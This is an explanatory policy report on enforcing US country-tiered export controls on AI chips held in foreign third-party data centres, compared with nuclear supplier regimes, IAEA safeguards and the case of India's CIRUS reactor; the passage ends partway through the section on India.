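# Enforcing country-tiered export controls on AI chips in foreign third-party data centres

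## How export tiers work, and what changes when chips sit in someone else's data centre

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or shipment of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Governments apply them mainly to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as reactor parts, machine tools and powerful computers. Most regimes sort recipient countries into tiers and apply the same conditions to every country in a tier, so a close ally may buy freely while another country needs a licence and an adversary can expect a refusal. Suppliers of nuclear equipment have sorted countries this way for decades, and from 1996 the United States used four tiers for buyers of its fastest computers.

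Since October 2022 the United States has applied controls of this kind to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). AI chips pose a problem that reactor parts do not, because their owner can sell access to them over a network. Many sit in third-party data centres, which are owned or run by someone other than the chips' exporter or the company using them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. The chips can stay in place for years while their users change. A tier based on the shipping address therefore controls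 where the chips may go, but not who may use them once they are there.

### From classification to "knowledge"

An exporter first classifies the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which *Part 738* divides into ten categories, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 (3 for electronics), and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090 (4 for computers). The exporter then checks the destination. For most goods, this means checking the classification against the Commerce Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control. For AI chips, the licence requirement depends on a different set of lists, the Country Groups.

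If no licence requirement applies, the exporter can ship the goods without a licence. If one does, the exporter may qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise, it applies to BIS for a licence, which authorises a particular transaction with named parties. BIS reviews applications under a published policy. Applicants can normally expect approval under a "presumption of approval" and refusal under a "presumption of denial". "Case by case" review carries no presumption either way.

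An exported item remains under US jurisdiction after delivery. Shipping servers on to another country is a re-export, while giving them to a new user or putting them to a new use within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either step can require its own licence. Whoever takes the step must obtain that licence, and this is often a foreign company that never dealt with the US exporter. According to WilmerHale, BIS now treats a change in a data centre "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, which would mean a transfer can happen without the servers moving.

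An exporter may also need a licence because of what an item will be used for, or by whom, even if it could otherwise supply the destination country freely. These end-use controls usually depend on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. An exporter that ignores plain warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense even if nobody has told it anything. One such sign would be an order for a thousand AI chips from a six-week-old trading firm that cannot name a data centre to put them in.

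The standard covers only what the exporter knows when it makes the sale. If it sells in good faith in March and the data centre takes on a forbidden customer in September, the exporter has not broken the rules, though whoever made the change may have.

### Two ways to draw a tier

The country lists are in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A is mostly members of the international control arrangements, with a column for each: the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods (A:1), the Missile Technology Control Regime (A:2), the Australia Group on chemical and biological items (A:3) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (A:4). The United States itself chooses the countries in two further columns, A:5 and A:6. Group B is a general list that covers most of the world, and Group C is empty. Group D lists countries of concern to the United States, with columns for national security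 (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) and missile (D:4) concerns, and for US arms embargoes (D:5). Group E contains only Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

The groups overlap. Israel is in A, B and D, and Saudi Arabia is in B and D. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* describes the groups as used mainly to decide whether a licence exception is available, and secondarily to trigger some end-use controls. A group therefore becomes a tier only when a rule attaches conditions to certain columns.

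In October 2023, BIS divided export destinations for AI chips into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), exporters needed a licence for any destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS presumed denial for D:5 and Macau, and approval for the others, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Exports to the rest of the world needed no licence on grounds of destination. The tiers remain broadly in place. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS still presumes approval for D:1 and D:4 destinations and denial for nearly all exports to D:5 or Macau.

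A country's tier can change for reasons that have little to do with chips. BIS copies D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and the State Department's list prevails where the two differ. D:5 has more than twenty members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United Arab Emirates had moved from Group D to Group A by August 2026. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are not in Group D, so the 2023 destination test did not cover them. When BIS came to regard them as diversion risks in November 2026, it had to add them by name.

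The other way to assign a tier is by the company's home country, regardless of where the chips are shipped. The 2023 rule also required a licence for chips going to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain), in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) adds the words "wherever located". A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore falls in China's tier, although a Malaysian company in the same city does not. Without this test, a Chinese company could have used a foreign branch to buy chips it could not import.

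The headquarters test is much harder to apply than the location test. Freight papers and a visit can confirm an address, but confirming an ultimate parent takes company records, perhaps from several jurisdictions, and the parent can change through a share sale that nobody at the data centre would notice. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme from that January, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this confusion. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test remained in force.

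### How much computing power

Conditions often depend on quantity as well as on the buyer, and for that BIS needs a unit. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition. The formula's factor of 2 counts these as two operations, so TPP equals trillions of operations per second times bit length. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense data, meaning without skipping zeros to gain speed. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800; National Law Review gives 15,832. The chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a designer can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed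 in another number format.

BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips in a group and calls the sum "aggregate TPP". A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold for the November 2026 rule on remote access. Counting chips would be misleading because newer chips have a much higher TPP. National Law Review puts one rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips at 2,592,000 TPP, equal to about 164 H100s. TPP is a theoretical peak based on the manufacturer's performance claims, so an idle chip has the same TPP as one that runs constantly.

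### Seven parties and what each can see

In a hypothetical case, a finance company in a middle-tier country, where BIS requires a licence and presumes approval, buys 1,000 H100s in 125 servers. It installs them in a hall leased from a property firm. A cloud provider runs the servers and rents them all to one software company, which trains models for its own customers. Dividing the roles this way is not unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that BIS itself had recognised that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the network and use the computing power.

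| Party | What it can normally see | Position under US export law |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers, serial numbers, some warranty and support requests | Needs any licence that its own sales require |
| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address, which chips are in which server | Same duty, even if the company and factory are foreign |
| Chip owner (the finance company) | The lease, the location, its contract with the cloud provider | Needs a licence for a controlled re-export or in-country transfer |
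| Building operator (the property firm) | Racks, electricity use, who comes through the door | Has duties if it possesses or is responsible for the chips; a pure landlord's position is less clear |
| Cloud provider | Accounts, payments, hours of use, network addresses; often not the work itself | Has duties as a party responsible for the hardware |
| Tenant | Its own work and its own customers | Receives no chip; the rules act on it through those who hold the hardware |
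| Tenant's customer | The model or results that it pays for | As for the tenant, one step further away |

Parties lower in this table know more about how the chips are used, but the law is easiest to enforce against those at the top. Nvidia, for example, has lawyers and assets in the United States but may never learn the tenant's name. BIS has tried to close this gap by making the better-informed parties screen customers on its behalf. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, on certain chip exports to China, required the company that receives the chips to check its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

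Most of the companies in the table are foreign, and the whole supply chain may be too. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but a Taiwanese company fabricates it, and the finished server may never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over such goods through the foreign direct product rule. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, an item made wholly abroad with no American parts still falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or of equipment derived from US technology. The rule covers nearly all advanced chips because their makers depend on American design software and production tools. For AI chips, it applies worldwide. A controlled foreign-made chip also remains subject to the EAR after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or server, according to an alert in the National Law Review (2026).

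This jurisdiction reaches far, but it covers only things, so it excludes computing time. BIS had earlier advised that the service of providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. It departed from that advice for AI chips in November 2026, and WilmerHale doubts whether existing statute supports every part of the change. Even where the US has jurisdiction, it may struggle to enforce its rules. An American fine is little threat to a property firm with no American assets, though its tenants may well worry about losing their supply of chips.

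### Three ways for the arrangement to fail

Suppose the finance company secretly trucks 60 of its 125 servers to a port and sells them into China. This is an unlicensed re-export, the oldest form of diversion, and it leaves physical traces. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would find empty racks, and the property firm would see its electricity sales to the hall drop by about half. Someone has to check, but a competent visit can establish whether the servers are gone.

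The user of the chips can change while the servers stay where they are. Suppose the software company's contract runs out and a company headquartered in Shenzhen rents the same 1,000 chips. An inspector would still count every chip, and a technical check would still find them in the right location. Only the contracts, bills and account logs would show a difference, and the cloud provider holds those. The hall might never have attracted attention in the first place. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance of May 2025 directed exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts, and 125 servers at roughly 10 kilowatts each draw little more than one megawatt. For some years it was also unclear whether the new tenancy broke any rule. The 2023 controls covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly state whether renting out computing time counted. The change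 is less visible if the original tenant stays and begins to train models for a Chinese customer. A&O Shearman reports that the November 2026 rule covers this indirect access too, but the cloud provider may see the same account, the same payments and much the same traffic as before.

The logs also fail to reveal hidden ownership. A tenant might be a Singapore company with local directors and a local bank account, owned through two holding companies by a parent in Shenzhen. The cloud provider's records would be complete and truthful, but they would list a customer from an acceptable country. Finding the parent would require tracing the shareholders through each company register, and some registers do not disclose them. The parent might also buy the tenant six months after the cloud provider has finished its checks. A company could also genuinely move its headquarters to Singapore and pass the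 headquarters test without concealing anything. BIS now expects data centres to ask about direct and indirect ownership or control. National Law Review reports that this is meant to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

A regime can be strong against one of these failures and do almost nothing about another, so it is more useful to ask four narrower questions than whether tiers work. These questions apply to reactors and supercomputers as well as rented chips. Does the regime sort countries, companies or particular sites? What test does it use, and can an outsider verify the answer? After delivery, does anyone check the object, its user or the user's owner? And what happens after a breach? The last question is easy to neglect because a government's strongest power, refusing a licence, works before the goods leave. Afterwards it can fine or prosecute those within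 its reach and cut others off from future supply, but the chips keep running. When BIS reaffirmed the headquarters test in May 2026, it urged companies to disclose past violations. But Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS also allowed bona fide data centre operators that were otherwise acting consistently with the EAR to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

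## Nuclear suppliers: which countries may buy what, and whether it slowed the spread of weapons

Reactor sales put controlled equipment on foreign premises decades before AI chip sales did. A power reactor may run for forty years or more in a plant that a foreign utility or government owns. Two related technologies can allow a country with a civilian nuclear power programme to make material for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is 0.7% in natural uranium, below 5% in most reactor fuel and about 90% in weapons-grade material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other main bomb material, from spent fuel. Supplier governments therefore decide separately which countries may buy reactors and fuel and which may buy enrichment and reprocessing technology, and they are much stricter about the latter.

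### Treaty members, outsiders and the trigger list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all its nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

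Anyone can check a country's class, because it depends on a historical date and whether the country signed the treaty. But signing is poor evidence of a government's intentions. Iraq and Libya were both non-nuclear-weapon members while they were trying to build weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members sell nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards, but it doesn't list the goods this covers. Suppliers therefore wrote their own lists. The most important belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. Its "trigger list" covers reactors, fuel, heavy water and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Exporting anything on the list triggers conditions including safeguards, physical protection, a promise not to use the goods in nuclear explosives, and limits on resale.

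At first these conditions applied only to the imported item. A country could run an imported reactor under inspection while also running an uninspected one of its own design. In 1992 the group began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, so the rule now determined which countries could buy at all. India, Israel and Pakistan could no longer buy reactors, although Russia and China continued some sales under what they described as older commitments. The group made an exception for India in 2008. Also in 1992, the group added a second list for dual-use goods such as machine tools and special steels.

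Until 2011, the group's guidelines called only for restraint in supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology. That year the group added criteria for buyers, including NPT membership, no unresolved breach of safeguards and adequate export controls. A buyer must also have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, or, until it does, belong to an approved regional arrangement. Argentina and Brazil meet this last requirement through their regional arrangement, under which they inspect each other's plants.

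| Buyer | Reactors and fuel | Enrichment and reprocessing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear-weapon NPT member with an Additional Protocol | Allowed under safeguards | Possible if it meets the other criteria, though discouraged |
| Non-nuclear-weapon NPT member without one | Allowed under safeguards | Barred, unless a regional arrangement applies |
| Israel and Pakistan | Barred, apart from older contracts and safety needs | Barred |

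The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and its guidelines are not binding, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy organisation. Each government applies the guidelines through its own licensing law, and the group has no inspectors or penalties of its own.

### What the United States adds

Before American exporters can sell a country a reactor or its fuel, the two governments also need an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. An agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must meet nine criteria. According to Kerr and Nikitin, these include permanent safeguards, a ban on any military use, physical security and a US right to demand everything back if the country explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. That last right would be hard to use, because shipping a radioactive reactor core out of a country that has just tested a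 bomb would take that country's help.

The consent rights matter more from day to day. The buyer needs US approval before it enriches, reprocesses or transfers to another country any material that was supplied by the United States or produced in a US-supplied reactor. This end-use control outlasts the sale, so a utility that wants to reprocess fuel twenty years after buying the reactor still needs approval. The United States sometimes gives approval in advance, as it did for Japanese reprocessing. Consent rights can work over such long periods because the spent fuel is still there to inspect when the buyer seeks approval.

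An agreement makes trade possible, but each export still needs authorisation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which normally checks for safeguards, physical security and retransfer limits. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a new agreement. If the agreement meets all nine criteria, it can take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, which usually means overriding a presidential veto. If the President exempts the agreement from any criterion, it can take effect only if Congress passes a law approving it.

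Totals for these agreements differ because some sources count the agreements themselves and others count the partners they cover. Kerr and Nikitin give more than 20 bilateral agreements, citing a 2010 government audit, plus similar ones with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation* counts 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan. Because the Euratom agreement covers all 27 EU members, Mondaq's count implies about 26 separate agreements.

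The US Energy Department controls nuclear technology and assistance separately from equipment, under a regulation known as Part 810, because an American engineer can advise on a foreign reactor without shipping any equipment. For countries on its list of "generally authorised" destinations, companies can provide most help with civil reactors without asking first. eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* includes not only Canada and Japan but also Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Morocco. The Energy Department added Thailand on 14 May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026), bringing the list to about fifty entries.

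Work for any other country needs a specific authorisation, as does help with enrichment or reprocessing anywhere. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2015 revision of the rule, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, kept Russia, India and China in the stricter category, although all three had signed Section 123 agreements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate country list, in eCFR's *General license for the export of nuclear reactor components*, for parts that companies can ship without an individual licence. So a country's nuclear tier, like its tier for chips, depends on which rule applies to the export.

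### Counting material inside a foreign plant

Under an IAEA safeguards agreement, a state must let inspectors into a plant whether a ministry, a local utility or a foreign investor owns it, and must make the operator keep accounts of its nuclear material. BIS has no such agreements with states for data centres.

The accounts work much like a warehouse's. The IAEA divides a plant into areas, and the operator of each records every receipt and removal of nuclear material. At intervals the operator takes stock, and inspectors check a sample of the results with their own measurements. The difference between the books and the stock has the name "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

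MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 5,000 kg of uranium, receives 20,000 kg and ships 19,000 kg. Its books should show 6,000 kg. If it measures 5,990 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg, which at 4% enrichment contains 0.4 kg of uranium-235. That is far below the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for one bomb. The threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it would need much more processing.

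Reactors are comparatively easy to monitor because their fuel comes in metal assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count. Used assemblies are so radioactive that moving one takes heavy shielding and a crane. Between inspections, cameras over the storage pool record any movement, and seals show whether anyone has opened the reactor or the containers. Seals won't stop a determined government from removing fuel, but they make it difficult to do so secretly.

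Plants that handle material as powder or liquid are harder to check. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Japan found in 2003 that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai plant after 25 years of operation, and recalculation later cut the figure to 59 kg. Nobody showed that any had been stolen. At such plants the IAEA relies more on cameras, process monitoring and inspectors who are always on site. This difficulty is one reason suppliers treat reprocessing so differently from reactors.

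All of this depends on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. They remain after misuse and give off radiation that instruments can identify. A bomb needs kilograms of material, and a reactor cannot make plutonium without leaving spent fuel behind. To build a weapon, a government has to take material away from where inspectors expect it or process it in a way that changes the material accounts. Rented computing time, by contrast, leaves no material for inspectors to measure.

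### Iraq's second programme

Accounting covers only the material and sites that inspectors know about, as Iraq's case showed. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and later bought a research reactor from France. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, before it started up, and Iraq then began a secret enrichment programme. IAEA inspectors continued to visit Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

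Iraq bought much of what it needed openly. One of its uranium enrichment methods used large electromagnets to separate isotopes, a technique the United States had used in the 1940s and later declassified, and few exporters were looking out for it. Iraq also bought machine tools, vacuum pumps and special steel for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that most modern enrichment plants use. Much of this counted as ordinary industrial equipment. Between 1985 and 1990 the US Commerce Department approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion. Most had no link to nuclear work, but some of the buyers belonged to Iraq's weapons establishment.

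After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to remove highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb before inspectors could react. The Gulf War ended that attempt. Iraq is unusually good evidence of how the system failed, because inspectors after the war had more access to sites, documents and scientists there than anywhere else. Safeguards had protected the declared fuel until the government decided to break them, and they had missed the undeclared programme altogether.

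The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list of 1992 was one response, and the Additional Protocol of 1997 was another. The protocol extends inspections from sites with nuclear material, which ordinary safeguards cover, to places that may have none, such as centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines. Governments must report more about their research and imports, and inspectors can come at short notice, ask to see undeclared sites and take environmental samples. Wiping a wall, for example, can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states and Euratom have ratified protocols. Governments can refuse a protocol or, as Iran did in 2021, stop applying it.

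### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia has refused, but the United States signed a Section 123 agreement with it anyway in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. The agreement went to Congress on 24 August. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported in early December that it would take effect after 14 December unless both chambers voted to stop it. A close Senate vote was still to come, but Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported that the House was not expected to vote before the deadline. President Trump had said that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

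Instead of an Additional Protocol, the agreement comes with a bilateral safeguards arrangement that the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit and take samples at "covered sites", where US-Saudi cooperation takes place, at 24 hours' notice. Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards agreement would still apply to nuclear material elsewhere in the country. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, argues that inspectors would lack a clear right to enter undeclared sites, the gap that Iraq exploited. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has called the inspection terms satisfactory. His judgement deserves weight, but based on the published text, the association seems right that the arrangement is better suited to detecting diversion from a known plant than to finding a hidden one.

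The other dispute is over enrichment. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up both enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment known as the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia has not made that commitment. Its agreement with the United States sets up a two-year joint study, after which the two governments could agree in writing to allow enrichment in the kingdom, up to 5% at first and up to 20% after a further study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. According to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), nothing obliges the United States to transfer enrichment technology. Two side letters remain classified, so outsiders cannot tell what else the governments have settled.

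Secretary of State Marco Rubio has defended the deal as a way to keep China and Russia out of the Saudi programme. The Arms Control Association replies that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 2011 criteria should stop them from supplying enrichment technology, and that neither has supplied it. The United States may be about to depart from the same criteria, which would make it harder to hold others to them. The Democratic majorities elected in November could make the agreement difficult to carry out even after it takes effect, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

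### Cancelled sales and the Khan network

The argument about rival suppliers goes back to the 1970s, when France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea, which had a secret weapons programme, dropped its plant in early 1976 after the United States threatened financing for its power reactors and raised doubts about the wider alliance. It has not built a reprocessing plant since. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, also under American pressure, but it had already handed over most of the plans. Pakistan moved its main effort to enrichment and had the means to build a bomb by the late 1980s.

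South Korea and Pakistan make a useful comparison because the supplier and the technology were the same. South Korea depended on American troops and loans, whereas Pakistan had another way to get a bomb and a rival that had just tested one. Refusing the plant probably slowed Pakistan's work on plutonium without changing the government's aim. West Germany went ahead with a 1975 agreement to supply Brazil with reactors, enrichment and reprocessing despite American pressure. Little of the sensitive technology worked there, and the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges separately.

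Pakistan also obtained centrifuge technology through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and supplier lists home in the mid-1970s. Buyers working for him ordered parts from European firms, often one component at a time or in unfinished form, so that orders did not match the control lists. An exporter could honestly classify a steel tube or an electrical inverter as uncontrolled.

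From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a bomb design. It traded through Dubai and had parts machined at a Malaysian factory whose managers said they believed the work was for the oil and gas industry. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Routine licensing had not exposed the network, but American and British intelligence had penetrated it by 2003, when a ship carrying parts to Libya was diverted to Italy and searched. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every state to have export controls.

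The network shows that a determined buyer could get around the suppliers' rules for years. It doesn't show how many other purchases those rules blocked, because failed orders rarely become widely known. Obtaining the goods also didn't guarantee success. Libya had bought centrifuges and parts since 1997, but much of the equipment was still in boxes when it gave up the programme in 2003.

### What the statistics can show

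Individual cases cannot show whether controls slowed the spread of weapons overall, so political scientists have compared many countries over time. But only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and perhaps twice as many have seriously tried, so classifying two or three countries differently can change a result.

Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that civil help trains scientists and makes a bomb look cheaper to build. Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, identified fourteen cases of "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. Countries that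 received such help were more likely to acquire weapons, while ordinary civil help made no clear difference. If Kroenig is right, it made sense for the suppliers to restrict sensitive assistance most strictly.

Neither result fully separates the effect of cooperation from a government's motives. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements as cover or preparation, so the records would show cooperation first and a weapons programme later even if the cooperation had changed nothing. Suppliers may also avoid buyers they distrust, which would hide some of the danger of cooperation. Both authors control for threats and wealth, but nobody can measure a government's secret intentions directly. Christoph Bluth raised a related objection in a 2010 exchange with Fuhrmann, arguing that motive must explain a good deal because most countries that received civil help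 never sought weapons.

Other work casts doubt on the size or even the direction of the effect. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons. He argues that a power programme brings skills but also attracts scrutiny and gives the country something to lose if suppliers cut it off. Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013) shows that foreign help sometimes delayed weapons programmes because leaders bought equipment that their organisations could not absorb. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested a large set of proposed causes and found that few gave consistent results across different models or had much predictive power. That is a reason to treat any single coefficient in this literature as provisional.

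Studies of pressure face a different difficulty, because successes are hard to see. If a threat of sanctions works, the government never starts a programme and nobody imposes the sanctions. Sanctions are then imposed mainly on the governments least willing to give in, which makes them look useless. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, therefore examines which countries started programmes after US laws of 1976 and 1977 threatened to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology. He finds that countries dependent on the United States largely stopped starting programmes, and that most of those that went ahead had little to lose. This fits South Korea and Pakistan well. But the NPT and American security guarantees were spreading in the same years, so it is hard to attribute the change to the threat alone.

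Pressure also works less well if the buyer can go elsewhere. Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers gives countries seeking weapons room to bargain, and that proliferation slows when the great powers can hold other suppliers to common limits. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that American nuclear assistance gave Washington influence, which it used to bring countries into the NPT and keep them there. But the countries readiest to accept American terms may have been those already content to stay without nuclear weapons, so some might have joined and stayed without the assistance.

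In *Botching the Bomb*, Jacques Hymans (2012) reports that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. Hymans blames bad management, since the later programmes were mostly in states whose leaders interfered with their scientists. The timing is also consistent with an effect from supplier controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues that refusing to sell the technology can't hold back a capable state indefinitely, because small teams in several countries developed basic centrifuges with modest equipment and little foreign help.

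## India: a supplied reactor, exclusion from trade and the 2008 exception

Suppliers equipped India with nuclear technology, shut it out of most nuclear trade for more than thirty years, and then readmitted it without requiring it to join the NPT. The exclusion followed India's first nuclear test, for which it used a reactor that Canada had given it for peaceful purposes.

### CIRUS and the meaning of "peaceful"

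Canada agreed in April 1956 to provide the research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and the two governments would settle the fuel supply before the reactor was ready to run. The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up at Trombay, near Mumbai, in 1960. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow its neutrons. Such reactors suit weapons work because operators can remove the fuel early, before unwanted isotopes build up in the plutonium.

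The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a memo of talks between American and Canadian diplomats, describes the fuel terms that Canada and India settled in February 1960. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India promised to use them and their plutonium only for peaceful purposes. India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and carry out the inspections. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel, which nobody could tell apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor. The American diplomat said that in his view Canada had no safeguards. His Canadian counterpart explained that India might otherwise have finished the reactor alone, and that Canada feared for its reputation if the reactor then failed.

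The United States sold India the heavy water, also without routine inspections. The contract of March 1960, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a cable, allowed India to use the water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

Neither promise settled whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing explosions for excavation and mining, and the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of such explosions. But by 1970 the State Department held that a "peaceful" explosive was technically indistinguishable from a weapon, so making one with CIRUS plutonium would break the heavy-water contract. It told India so in a diplomatic note that November. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according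 to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*.

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from fuel from the CIRUS reactor (National Security Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011). India's foreign secretary told the US embassy that the explosion was peaceful and that the technology could help with mining. Schneider, the embassy's deputy head, noted in the cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974) that India did not accept the American reading of the contract. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

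The suppliers had no agreed way to settle the disagreement and were unsure of the facts. In August 1974, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission still wanted to clarify whether American heavy water had helped to produce the plutonium. The commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) advised against raising CIRUS with India until the two governments had finished discussing assurances on Tarapur, a power station with American reactors. CIRUS had not moved or changed hands, so checking its location would not have shown how it was used.

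### Tarapur and three decades of exclusion

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's nuclear test and ended it in 1976. The main supplier governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and Canada also threatened to withhold nuclear supplies from governments that had not ratified the NPT, and Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified it within about two years of the test.

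Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities before the United States would export reactors or fuel to them. US law still counted India as a non-nuclear-weapon state, despite its test. The condition also applied to existing agreements after a grace period of up to two years.

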